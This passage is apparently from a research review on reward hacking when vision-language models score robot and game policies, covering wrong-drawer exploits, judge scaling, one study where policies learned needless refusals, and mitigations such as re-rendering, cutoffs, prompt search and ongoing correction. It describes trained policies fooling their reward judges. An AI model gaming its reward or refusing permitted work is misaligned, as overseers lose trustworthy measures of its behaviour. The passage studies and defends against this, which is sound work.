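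A simulator can supply the labels, and for a physical robot a person can supply them by watching one batch of videos. The check was correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it to full training of the policy. They made seven of the predictions before training and two afterwards. This is good evidence for the rule, though the nine studies covered only two tasks and mostly used versions of one reward model. The check also flagged a problem on real images. In the physical robot's videos, Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-drawer failures an average score of .59, compared with .10 for all its attempts.

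The check can catch a failure only if someone anticipates and labels it, and if the initial policy produces it at least occasionally. A humanoid learning to kneel from scratch starts with more or less random movements, so its first attempts would contain few successes or plausible near misses to compare.

If the check predicts a problem, training the policy less is unlikely to solve it. In the second drawer study, Luo and colleagues tested the policies after 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds of training. Wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points, and success by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4. Stopping early would have avoided some of these failures but also given up some of the improvement in success.

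### Re-rendering the scene without the mistake

A wrong-drawer failure scores high because the robot moves an object that the instruction doesn't name. Luo and colleagues removed that part of the score by changing the pictures, without changing Robometer. After each attempt, their program returned to the saved simulator state for each of the eight frames, put the unnamed objects back where they had started, and rendered the frame again. If the robot had pulled out the upper drawer, Robometer received pictures in which that drawer hadn't moved.

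On the initial policy's attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from .61 to .19, below the overall average of .27, while the average for successes stayed at .61. The check therefore predicted that wrong-drawer failures would not increase. After training, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, nearly the same as with the ground-truth reward. On the physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and the success rate was about the same. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

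Two control experiments support this explanation. When Luo and colleagues rendered the frames again without moving anything back, the policies still learned the error, so the second rendering alone didn't cause the improvement. They also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. This rule failed on the drawer task because the initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Training under the rule reduced successes from 88 to 25.

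The method needs no labels of success or failure, but it needs a simulator that can restore and edit the scene. It works only for errors that involve moving the wrong object. It would not help with a gripper that merely lines up with its target from the camera's viewpoint, because no object that the task doesn't name has moved.

### From trained judges to off-the-shelf encoders

Robometer and RoboReward were fine-tuned on robot videos before Luo and colleagues froze them. None of these experiments used plain CLIP. The closest model to it was LIV, which gives a similarity reward. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) created LIV by training CLIP further on videos of people, not robots, working in kitchens. Luo and colleagues used LIV to train the selector over 24 noise sequences.

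On the stacking task with a blue decoy, successes fell in all four LIV runs, from 15–24 of 64 attempts before training to 2–6 after, while decoy stacks rose from 15–21 to 36–53. Selectors trained on the ground truth succeeded 51–63 times, yet their LIV scores ended up lower than the untrained selector's, so doing the task lowered the score.

The same four selectors showed no clear increase in wrong stacks with the near-red decoy, and none of six LIV runs on the drawer task increased wrong-drawer failures. However, although LIV's score rose by about .022 in four of those six runs, success did not reliably improve in any of them. The selector had found images that LIV scored higher but that had little to do with opening the middle drawer.

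Similarity rewards differ little between images, but this doesn't make them safer, because training can magnify small differences. In each stacking run, LIV's average similarity rose by less than .01, from about −.170 to −.163, while the robot's behavior changed almost completely. The training algorithm rescaled the rewards within each batch or group of attempts. In the exponential formula, multiplying every score by 100 has the same effect as dividing β by 100.

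The formula also applies to plain CLIP, because its derivation doesn't depend on how the score is computed, but different outcomes may score above average. Off-the-shelf encoders are probably at least as likely as Robometer to confuse two drawers, since they did very badly on Delisle and Perona's tests of object position and weren't trained on mismatched robot videos. But this confusion makes wrong-drawer failures more common only if the encoder also scores them above other failures. In Minigrid, CLIP gave nearly the same score to every wrong square, so the reward did little to favor one failure over another.

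Existing comparisons don't show how often off-the-shelf encoders would meet both conditions. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model trained on robot demonstrations matched videos to instructions more clearly than LIV or RoboCLIP did on 17 simulated tasks. Sontakke and colleagues reported good results for RoboCLIP's off-the-shelf encoder on tasks from the same benchmark. For a given task, its scores followed the true reward most closely when it was given the correct description. Most of these tasks involve different objects, such as a door or a button, so an encoder can often find the right description by recognizing the object. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, however, both drawers were in every picture. Scoring the initial policy's 512 drawer attempts with plain CLIP would show, without any training, whether it makes the same mistake.

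## Whether larger models remove the problem

A reward model that confuses two drawers may be too small. Robometer, RoboReward and LIV are all small compared with the best current vision-language models, and a better model might score the wrong drawer as low as any other failure.

A larger model could score typical images or videos more accurately on average, and it could also be more likely to give its highest score to the intended task. Average accuracy is much easier to measure, but strong training moves a policy toward whatever behavior earns the most reward in its environment. A model can therefore become much more accurate on average and still give its highest score to the wrong behavior.

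### Four sizes of CLIP

Rocamonde and colleagues used four CLIP models of different sizes to train the humanoid to kneel. The three smaller models gave a success rate of 0%, and the largest gave 100%.

They also compared each model's scores with a person's labels on a set of frames, some of which showed the robot kneeling. Their measure, the EPIC distance, says how much two reward functions disagree. For a goal like kneeling it reduces to

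D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the scores and the labels. The distance is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.71 for unrelated scores and 1 for exactly opposite ones. It fell smoothly as the models grew, by roughly the same amount for each doubling in size. The reward improved gradually, then, while success jumped from nothing to everything between the two largest models.

Preliminary experiments with smaller CLIP models produced some behavior that looked like reward hacking. It went away completely with larger models, and the researchers were somewhat surprised to find so little of it. The policy with the highest CLIP reward also really knelt. Both findings are evidence about the top-scoring behavior, not just about accuracy.

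Baumli and colleagues found a similar trend in their simulated home with encoders of 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. On recorded episodes, larger encoders gave a better trade-off between precision (the share of rewards given for real successes) and recall (the share of real successes that were rewarded). Agents trained on the larger encoders' rewards also earned more true reward on goals held out from training. Image generators are a harsher test because they can exploit errors that a robot can't reach. *RewardDance* (2025) reports less reward hacking in image generators, too, as its reward models grew from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters.

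The case that larger models help is fairly good. A policy can exploit a reward model only if some wrong behavior scores well, and a better model should give high scores to fewer wrong behaviors. In the humanoid and simulated-home experiments, policies trained with larger models behaved better, which is more convincing than better scores on recordings.

### What the kneeling test leaves open

The comparison of success rates covers one task and two training runs per model. The models also differed in training data as well as size, since the smallest came from OpenAI and the other three from a different project.

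The small models' 0% results on kneeling could mean that policies exploited the reward or that the reward was too noisy to learn from. The jump to 100% may therefore mean that the largest model made learning possible rather than removed exploits. The largest model still failed completely at crossed arms.

A small EPIC distance can't show that a larger model removes the problem either. Suppose a person labels 1,000 frames, half of them kneeling. CLIP gives every kneeling frame 0.30 and every other frame 0.20, except for one odd crouch that gets 0.35. The correlation is 0.996 and the distance is 0.05, both close to perfect. But the crouch scores highest, so a policy that can hold it for 100 steps will get more reward than one that kneels for 100 steps. The frames a person collects may not even include the crouch.

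The optimization pressure was also modest, because the humanoid could change only its pose in front of a fixed camera and training used a standard algorithm. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that future work test how robust these rewards are to optimization by agents. They expect better models to fix the specific failures they saw, but not the problem of sentences that leave out part of what the person wanted. They think this risk grows with the complexity of the task, and call independent monitoring of the trained agents "crucial".

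### Newer models are more accurate on average

Lee and colleagues built a benchmark for RoboReward of 2,831 robot videos, each with a human-checked score from 1 to 5. The table gives the average error, in points, for models of different sizes.

| Family | Average error by size |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B: 1.61; 7B: 1.17; 32B: 1.14; 72B: 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL | 4B: 1.03; 8B: 0.89; 30B: 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | nano: 1.30; mini: 0.69; full: 0.81 |
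| RoboReward | 4B: 0.85; 8B: 0.67 |

Error mostly falls with model size, but not reliably. The 30B version of Qwen3-VL was no better than the 8B version, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both did worse than GPT-5. Training on robot failures helped more than size did. RoboReward-8B, which is the 8B Qwen3-VL with that training added, beat every larger model in the test.

GPT-5 mini's lead over the full GPT-5 is suspicious. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to check the labels, threw out examples it rejected, and showed its reasoning to the people who did the final check. The surviving labels probably agree with GPT-5 mini more than they should.

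More recent models have caught up. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, list an error of 0.66 for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark, or 0.63 at its highest reasoning setting, with no robot training at all. They also tested 28 models from four families on ranking good, mediocre and failed attempts, and the more capable models generally ranked them better. GPT-6 Astra reached an agreement of 0.71 with the correct ranking and Gemini 4 Argon 0.73, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for Robometer. (Memmel and colleagues suspect that Gemini 4 Argon had trained on the test videos.)

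These results depended on how they asked. Their method, Describe and Assess, splits the work so that the model can't assume the robot did what it was told:

1. The model lists the objects in the scene, using both the video and the instruction.
2. It describes what happens in each frame, with the list of objects but without the instruction.
3. In a separate call, it reads the description and the instruction, writes down what complete success would look like, and scores each frame against that.

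On a second benchmark, which Memmel and colleagues filmed themselves, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's agreement from about 0.44 to 0.67. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6 Astra raised it to 0.79. Some other methods got worse with more capable models. TOPReward, for example, which reads off the probability of the word "true", ranked attempts less well.

The instruction is hidden because VLMs tend to assume success. In one example, Memmel and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to reward the robot for unfolding it. The model wrote a program that measured how much the pixels changed from frame to frame, so any movement would have earned reward. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon still showed some of this bias when asked for progress scores directly, at least in the examples Memmel and colleagues present.

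These results are good evidence that average accuracy is rising. But the benchmarks consist of fixed recordings, and no policy had searched for videos that these models would misjudge. The wrong-drawer experiments showed that a policy can learn to exploit an error even when the reward model scores real successes higher on average.

### Training against stronger judges

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a large model that Google trained partly on robot data and intended for tasks that include estimating progress. When Lee and colleagues used it as the reward function for a physical robot arm, success rose only from 5% to 10% at moving the toy monkey and from 10% to 45% at opening the drawer. RoboReward-8B, a much smaller model, had raised both success rates far more.

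Some of the model's mistakes were basic. In one attempt, the gripper dropped to the right of the drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave 5 out of 5. It also gave 5 when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel, and only 2 when the robot did open the drawer. Lee and colleagues then asked the model to describe the video of the first attempt. It described the objects correctly but reported that the fingers closed around the handle and pulled. It seems to have described how a robot usually opens a drawer instead of what happened in the video.

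These errors show that large models still produce false positives, but a few examples and a low success rate don't establish that the policy exploited them. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *SOLE-R1*, where they trained policies on 40 tasks across four simulators and a physical robot. Each policy started with random movements, and its only reward was a VLM's estimate of progress.

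Policies reached at least 50% success on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on five with Gemini. They reached that level on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1, an 8B model that Schroeder and colleagues had trained to reason about robot videos.

Schroeder and colleagues also compared the highest progress the judge reported in each episode with the highest true reward. With GPT-5 and the Gemini models as judges, most failures combined high reported progress with low true reward, which they classify as reward hacking. When policies trained with SOLE-R1 failed, the reported progress was usually low too, so the policy had learned too little rather than learned to exploit the judge. In a manual review, they attributed 42% of GPT-5's failures and 38% of Gemini 3 Pro's to the judge reporting a success that the images contradicted, compared with 9% of SOLE-R1's. For example, a judge might mistake a gripper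 close to an object for a grasp, or classify an object as lifted when the gripper was only blocking the view.

This is the best available evidence against relying on size. The judges were among the strongest general models of their time, yet the highest-scoring behavior that training found was often wrong. The result still calls for caution, partly because Schroeder and colleagues were promoting their own model. Also, a single misjudged frame can raise an episode's maximum score, so some of the gap could be noise that the policy did not learn to exploit.

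The SOLE-R1 experiments with altered training data kept the model's size the same. Removing real failed attempts from the training data and keeping only expert videos, some with stretches reversed, made exploitation substantially more common. The model then counted a gripper hovering near a handle as progress. Training on failures apparently matters a lot, and a general model may have seen very few of them, however large it is.

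Memmel and colleagues report a more hopeful result with a newer general model. A physical robot had to put fruit in a bowl, but its initial policy kept picking up an ice cream cone and succeeded only 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash, using Describe and Assess, gave no reward for the cone and a high reward for the banana. After about 90 minutes of training, the robot succeeded every time. With TOPReward, which scored both objects highly, the success rate was only 5%.

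This is the same type of error as opening the wrong drawer, and here the judge avoided it. But TOPReward used a different and smaller model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of the questions. It also covers only one task with one obvious wrong object, and a cone is easier to tell from a banana than one drawer is from another. Memmel and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra only on recordings, so whether policies can exploit it remains open.

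Some errors shouldn't depend much on the model. A 27B model judged the simulated arm that lined its gripper up with the camera, and a larger model would have received the same single view.

### Larger policies are a different question

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared policies, rather than judges, ranging from 2B to 32B. The policies were versions of Qwen3-VL that answered questions about images and had to refuse the dangerous ones, so they never acted in a scene. The rewards in the main comparison were two simple rules. One scored only the form of the answer and strongly favored refusals, while the other also checked for keywords from a reference answer.

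A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged which answers were reward hacking. The table shows the percentages.

| Policy size | Form only | Form and keywords |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 |

Larger policies exploited the same reward less, perhaps because they started with better answers and training changed them less. The reward was no better, and needless refusals still earned reward at every policy size. With the form-only rule, 54.9% of the 32B policy's answers were worse than those of the same model before reinforcement learning, compared with 26.4% with the keyword rule. The study shows that a more capable policy doesn't fix a bad reward, but it provides little evidence about whether a larger reward model would help a robot.

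In one smaller experiment, on questions about charts, Yao and colleagues added a large judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, to the reward to check whether answers matched the image. The rate of reward hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. However, the same model also graded the results, so if the policy had learned to fool it, that would have counted as an improvement.

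## Protecting a fixed reward and correcting it during training

Even the most accurate reward models make mistakes that a policy can find. Designers can leave the pretrained model fixed and change how they convert its scores into reward, or they can keep adjusting the reward while the policy learns.

The Stanford students added a second camera view, and Luo and colleagues re-rendered the scenes. Both changed only the images the model received. Other methods change the formula applied to the model's scores or the wording of its prompt.

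### BiMI: one payment above a cutoff

Huang and colleagues' first game agents could get as much reward from many mediocre matches to the instructions as from a few good ones. The researchers' remedy, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), gives a reward at most once for each instruction, and only if the similarity reaches a cutoff.

To choose the cutoff, they take clips that really do match their instructions and find the score that 90% of these clips reach. The reward is

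r = max(1[s ≥ q] − p(l), 0)

Here, s is the similarity between the agent's recent play and instruction l, and q is the cutoff. The square bracket equals 1 if s reaches the cutoff and 0 otherwise. The term p(l) reduces the reward for instructions that match too often. It equals the number of times the previous version of the policy reached the cutoff for l, divided by the total for all instructions.

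Suppose the previous policy reached the cutoff for "climb the ladder" on 30% of its steps and for two other instructions on 5% each. Then p(l) is 0.75 for the ladder and 0.125 for each of the others, so climbing the ladder earns 0.25 and each of the others earns 0.875. If the encoder mistakes almost any movement for ladder climbing, the agent gains little from that error.

The deduction depends heavily on how many instructions there are. With the 97 instructions for Montezuma's Revenge, p(l) averages about 0.01, so only an instruction with unusually frequent matches loses much. With a single instruction, p(l) is 1 and the reward is always zero, so the deduction would be useless for a task like kneeling. The deduction also keeps the reward from being completely fixed, because the policy's earlier behavior changes the reward for matching each instruction, even though the encoder and the cutoff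 stay the same.

The table compares the original similarity rewards with BiMI. DEIR is the bonus for seeing new things.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixl2R, original | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, cutoff only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, original | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
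| ELLM-, cutoff only | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM-, BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM-, BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

BiMI clearly helped in Montezuma's Revenge when the agent also had DEIR, which scored only 0.174 alone. With both, the agent received very little reward for falling off cliffs and grabbed the key in the first room more often. In Minigrid, BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score, but DEIR alone already reached 55.5, so the language rewards added little or nothing.

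In Crafter, subtracting p(l) made the results worse. Huang and colleagues point out that the agent has to repeat some actions, such as drinking water, to stay alive. The formula doesn't distinguish instructions that match often because the encoder is wrong from those that match often because the agent has to repeat an action. Every version in the table also scored below the 16.8 that agents reached in Crafter with no added reward.

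A cutoff removes low-scoring false positives but not high-scoring ones. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, for instance, the 60% cutoff let through a larger share of wrong-drawer failures than of successes. Huang and colleagues' calibration ensures that most true matches pass, but it uses no wrong clips, so it can't guarantee that few wrong clips will pass.

### MARVL: a cutoff based on background scores

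Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, calibrate their cutoff on ordinary behavior instead of successes. They record the similarity scores from the first 10,000 steps of training, when the robot is mostly doing nothing useful, and set the cutoff θ at a chosen quantile of those scores. The reward is then

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(s − θ)))

where s is the similarity and κ sets how sharply the reward rises around the cutoff. With invented values of θ = 0.20 and κ = 50, a similarity of 0.10 earns 0.007, a similarity of 0.20 earns 0.5, and a similarity of 0.30 earns 0.993.

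This stops the robot from collecting a little reward at every step for irrelevant movements, but it makes confident mistakes worse. A wrong pose that scores 0.30 now earns almost 150 times as much as one that scores 0.10, compared with three times as much under plain similarity. An exploit that the policy discovers after the first 10,000 steps also has no effect on θ.

Besides the cutoff, MARVL fine-tunes a small CLIP model before policy training, using 500 images from several camera angles, so that its embeddings depend more on the scene and less on the viewpoint. It also splits each task into stages and projects the embeddings onto a task direction, which is similar to goal-baseline regularization. On eight simulated robot-arm tasks, policies trained with MARVL learned faster and succeeded more often than those trained with earlier similarity rewards, and on some tasks they did better than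 policies trained with the simulator's hand-written reward.

When Zhou and colleagues removed their cutoff, the robot took longer to learn to open a door, and its performance at pressing a button collapsed during training. The cutoff seems to help, but the agents also received the simulator's success reward, so the experiment doesn't show that the cutoff would protect a policy trained on similarity alone. Zhou and colleagues write that BiMI "has not effectively solved the false positive problem", and the same is probably true of their cutoff.

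### RARM: paying only for confident progress

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a robot for advancing along a single successful demonstration. Its reward model compares short video clips using the image encoder DINOv3 with small added layers. It takes no text, so it is not a VLM. Yang and colleagues train the model once on general-purpose videos and keep its weights fixed while policies learn.

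The reward works as follows:

1. The program cuts the demonstration into overlapping five-frame clips. It gives each clip a progress value between 0 and 1, according to its position in the video.
2. During training, the program compares the robot's latest five frames with every clip in the demonstration and picks the best match.
3. If the match is strong enough, and its progress value is higher than any the robot has reached so far, the robot receives a reward of 1.
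4. Otherwise the robot receives nothing, and its recorded progress stays the same.

Each clip has its own threshold for a strong enough match. The program sets these thresholds beforehand by comparing the demonstration with itself.

A robot can't earn anything under this rule by holding a pose or repeating a movement. Exploiting a false match also yields less reward than it would with plain similarity. Suppose the demonstration has 40 clips and the robot has reached clip 5. If it finds a pose that falsely matches clip 38, it earns 1 and can earn at most 2 more. If it goes through the clips one by one, it earns 33 by clip 38. However, a robot that triggers the false match by accident then gets no reward for the real steps in between.

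To test the confidence threshold, Yang and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding a cloth. The failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one with the threshold, and about 1.9 times as much without it. When they applied the same rule about new progress to Robometer's scores, the failed attempt earned 0.88 times as much as the successful one. The results on physical robots are more convincing than this single pair of attempts. The table shows successes out of 30 after 90 training attempts.

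| Task | Before training | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Take an eraser out of a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM has trouble with repetitive tasks because the same image can appear at several points in the demonstration. It may also miss small details of contact or grip that the camera doesn't show. A very strict threshold doesn't solve these problems, since in simulation it blocked reward for real progress and slowed learning. A wrong action that closely resembles the demonstration, such as opening the drawer next to the right one, might still pass.

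### Demo2Reward: searching for a better prompt

After the failure with the nut and the peg, Gumbsch and colleagues developed Demo2Reward, which changes only the instruction given to the VLM. It needs 3 to 20 successful demonstrations in which someone has marked when the task is complete. The researchers used 3 in simulation and 10 for the physical robot.

The program first cuts each demonstration into clips of increasing length, most of which show an unfinished task. A second VLM then receives a demonstration, the current instruction and some examples of clips that the reward model judged wrongly, and it writes a new instruction. The program keeps the new instruction if it improves this score:

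score = (share of unfinished clips judged unfinished) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips judged finished)

The search stops after 100 rounds. Gumbsch and colleagues run it ten times, choose the best instruction, and keep that instruction fixed while the policy learns.

For the task of moving a can into a bin, the search reduced false positives from 26.1% of unfinished clips to zero. It also reduced the share of finished clips that the model recognized, from 100% to 68.8%. The formula's score still rose from 0.749 to 1.007. An instruction that made the model reject every clip would have scored 1.000, so recognizing success adds very little to the score. This is why some searches got stuck on an instruction that always gives zero reward, and why Gumbsch and colleagues run several searches.

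Some of the best instructions described the scene inaccurately. One called a blue stick red, apparently because the gripper's position made the stick look red to the VLM. An instruction like this could stop working if the lighting or camera changed, and Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting to a few demonstrations.

The new instructions led to much better policies. On four simulated tasks, Demo2Reward beat RoboReward, RoboCLIP and the same VLM with its original instruction, in some cases by about 40 percentage points. On the physical robot, the policy learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as one trained on the true reward. Unlike in the simulated tests of MARVL and RARM, the policy received no true success signal while it learned, so these experiments are better evidence that the reward can train a policy without one.

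The false-positive rate of zero, though, covers only unfinished clips from attempts that went on to succeed. None of the clips shows a robot moving the wrong can or dropping the right one beside the bin. A policy may fail in these ways once it starts to explore, and the search doesn't show how the model will score those failures.

### FuRL: learning from the policy's successes

A designer with access to a true success signal can use it to correct the reward during training. *FuRL* keeps the embedding model LIV frozen but passes its image and text embeddings through two small networks that continue to learn. The reward is the cosine similarity between the two networks' outputs, plus a reward of 1 from the simulator when the robot succeeds.

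The small networks learn by ranking images. For an image o⁺ from a successful attempt and an image o⁻ from a failed one, the loss is

L = max(0, r(o⁻) − r(o⁺) + δ)

where δ is a margin. The loss is zero once the successful image scores higher by at least δ. A similar loss makes later images in a successful attempt score higher than earlier ones. If a robot earns high similarity by hovering near a window without touching the handle, those images come from failed attempts, and training lowers their scores relative to images from successes. The labels are rough, because the opening frames of a successful attempt and a failed one may look identical.

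None of this works until the robot has succeeded at least once. Until then, FuRL ranks images by how close their embeddings are to that of a goal image. It also alternates control of the robot between the main agent and a second agent trained only on the simulator's success reward, which can move the robot away from a position where the similarity reward has trapped it.

The table shows average success rates, in percent, on ten simulated tasks with fixed goals.

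| Training | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Success reward only | 37 |
| Success reward and frozen LIV | 28 |
| The same, with a second agent taking turns | 54 |
| FuRL | 76 |

Agents did worse with the frozen similarity reward than with no similarity reward. About half of FuRL's improvement over frozen LIV comes from taking turns with a second agent, and most of the rest comes from adapting the embeddings. With CLIP in place of LIV, FuRL raised the average from 38% to 70%. But it never succeeded at inserting a peg or at picking up an object and placing it somewhere. These tasks require several steps, and without any successes the networks have no good examples to learn from.

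FuRL is a good way to correct a reward when a reliable success signal exists, but many people use VLM rewards because they don't have one. Without that signal, corrections have to come from human feedback or another model's judgments.

### What happened when the corrections stopped

Two early studies of rewards learned from preferences compared continuing corrections with a reward model that no longer changed. Neither used a VLM.

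Christiano and colleagues usually collected comparisons throughout training, but in one experiment they collected them all at the start. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and it could keep the ball in play forever by repeating the same movements. The early comparisons were of an unskilled policy's play, and a reward network trained on them had learned only part of what winning requires.

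In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games while updating the reward network with up to 6,800 comparisons between clips. A program supplied most of the comparisons by checking which clip earned more points in the game. They then froze the reward network from the most successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

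The new agent didn't do significantly better in any game, even though it had a fully trained reward from the beginning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, which is clear evidence that the agent was exploiting the reward.

The reward network's errors probably hadn't mattered in the original run because the first agent never found them, or people corrected them when it did. The new agent took a different route through the game and found errors that nobody had corrected. Ibarz and colleagues saw similar drops in score during ordinary training, especially when they added mistakes to the labels, but those drops were temporary. They found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward networks.

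These results are the best argument for continuing to correct a reward, but they may overstate the problem for VLMs. The Atari reward networks were small and trained on only a few thousand comparisons. A pretrained VLM has been trained on far more images, and its errors may be harder for a policy to find. However, an off-the-shelf VLM may never have been trained on the task itself, as the Atari networks were.

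Ghosh and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that a VLM reward model that stops learning doesn't always fail later, and that better training beforehand can replace some of the later corrections. They add small layers to LIV that learn only while human labels are still arriving, and then stay fixed. Success later fell if the layers had learned from human preferences alone, but stayed high without extra human labels if they had also learned to predict the robot's actions. The comparison isn't clean, however, because a separate reward network kept learning from the VLM's labels in both versions.

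### How fresh labels fix an exploit, and when they don't

In RL-VLM-F and similar methods, fresh comparisons can lower an exploit's score, but how fast depends on how common the exploit is. Suppose it appears in a share x of the latest clips and the program draws two at random. The pair is useful for correcting the exploit if exactly one clip contains it, which happens with probability 2x(1 − x). If the exploit appears in 1% of clips, only about 2% of pairs are useful, compared with half of pairs if it appears in 50%. This may be one reason Ibarz and colleagues saw scores drop before they recovered.

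When 99% of clips show the exploit, the share of useful pairs falls back to 2%, because almost every pair contains two examples of it. Drawing one clip of each pair from older behavior or keeping a record of earlier successes would avoid this.

More labels help only if the labeler recognizes the exploit. The program that labeled most of the Atari clips had access to the game's score, but a VLM has only the camera images and may keep rating the exploit higher. People can miss an exploit too. OpenAI's simulated hand learned to hover in front of its object while people were still labeling its behavior.

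Human labelers can also introduce new errors. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, labelers tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, perhaps to encourage it. This led to what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated a pointless behavior because it had become rewarding. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than those trained on labels from the game score.

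### Whether to fix the reward or correct it

The best argument for a fixed reward is that people can examine it before training and know that it won't change. Luo and colleagues' check for wrong-object failures depends on this. If the reward changes after the check, the policy may be able to exploit an error that looked harmless. A fixed reward also prevents the policy from influencing what counts as success. An exploit may receive too much reward, but the policy can't increase that reward by producing misleading examples. A fixed reward also makes learning easier. Christiano and colleagues chose their learning algorithms partly because these cope better with a changing reward.

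The best argument for correction is that nobody can list all of a large model's errors in advance. Training is an effective way to find the ones that matter because it leads the policy to them. Designers then only have to correct the errors their policy reaches, rather than make the model accurate on every possible image. With a fixed reward, the policy can exploit those errors for as long as training continues, and a more capable policy may reach more of them.

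Whether to correct the reward during training should depend mostly on where the corrections come from. A policy trained with FuRL influences which images the small networks learn from, but the simulator decides which attempts succeeded, so the policy can't turn a failure into a success by making it look better. A person who can check the drawer in person provides a similar safeguard. In these cases, correction is probably worth the loss of a fixed standard.

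If the only labeler is the same VLM with the same camera view, there is much less reason to update the reward. Updating would give the policy some influence over the reward and tell the designers little about whether the policy was doing the task. A fixed reward with a cutoff or a confidence threshold, checked against a few hundred labeled attempts, seems safer.

### Updating between training runs

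Designers can also keep the reward fixed during each run and correct it only between runs. They train a policy, look at its highest-scoring attempts, and change the vision-language model or the prompt if some of them failed. Before the next run, they test the new reward on all the attempts they have saved, including successes that it should still reward.

Correcting the reward between runs has most of the advantages of a fixed reward, because the policy can't change the reward it is currently training on. Its behavior still influences the next version, but more slowly, and a person can reject a bad change. Designers can also correct errors they didn't anticipate. The main drawback is the time it takes. If a run takes 35 hours, as it did for the Stanford students, ten rounds of correction would take more than two weeks.

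One round of corrections may not be enough. Ibarz and colleagues corrected their reward networks thousands of times before freezing them, and new agents still exploited them in three games. Those agents started from scratch, so they may have behaved in ways that the earlier labels didn't cover. Continuing from the previous policy might keep the next run closer to behavior the labels cover, but the run would also start with any bad behavior that policy had learned.

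Corrections can sometimes carry over to new tasks. Ghosh and colleagues took layers trained on human labels for closing a door and used them as the starting point for closing a drawer. With 500 new human labels, the robot did as well as one trained by an established method with 2,000.

Demo2Reward would be easy to use this way. After each run, designers could add the policy's high-scoring failures to the unfinished clips and repeat the prompt search. The clips would then include wrong objects and near misses, which successful demonstrations don't contain. If no wording made the VLM reject those failures while still recognizing real successes, the designers would know they needed a different model or camera view.
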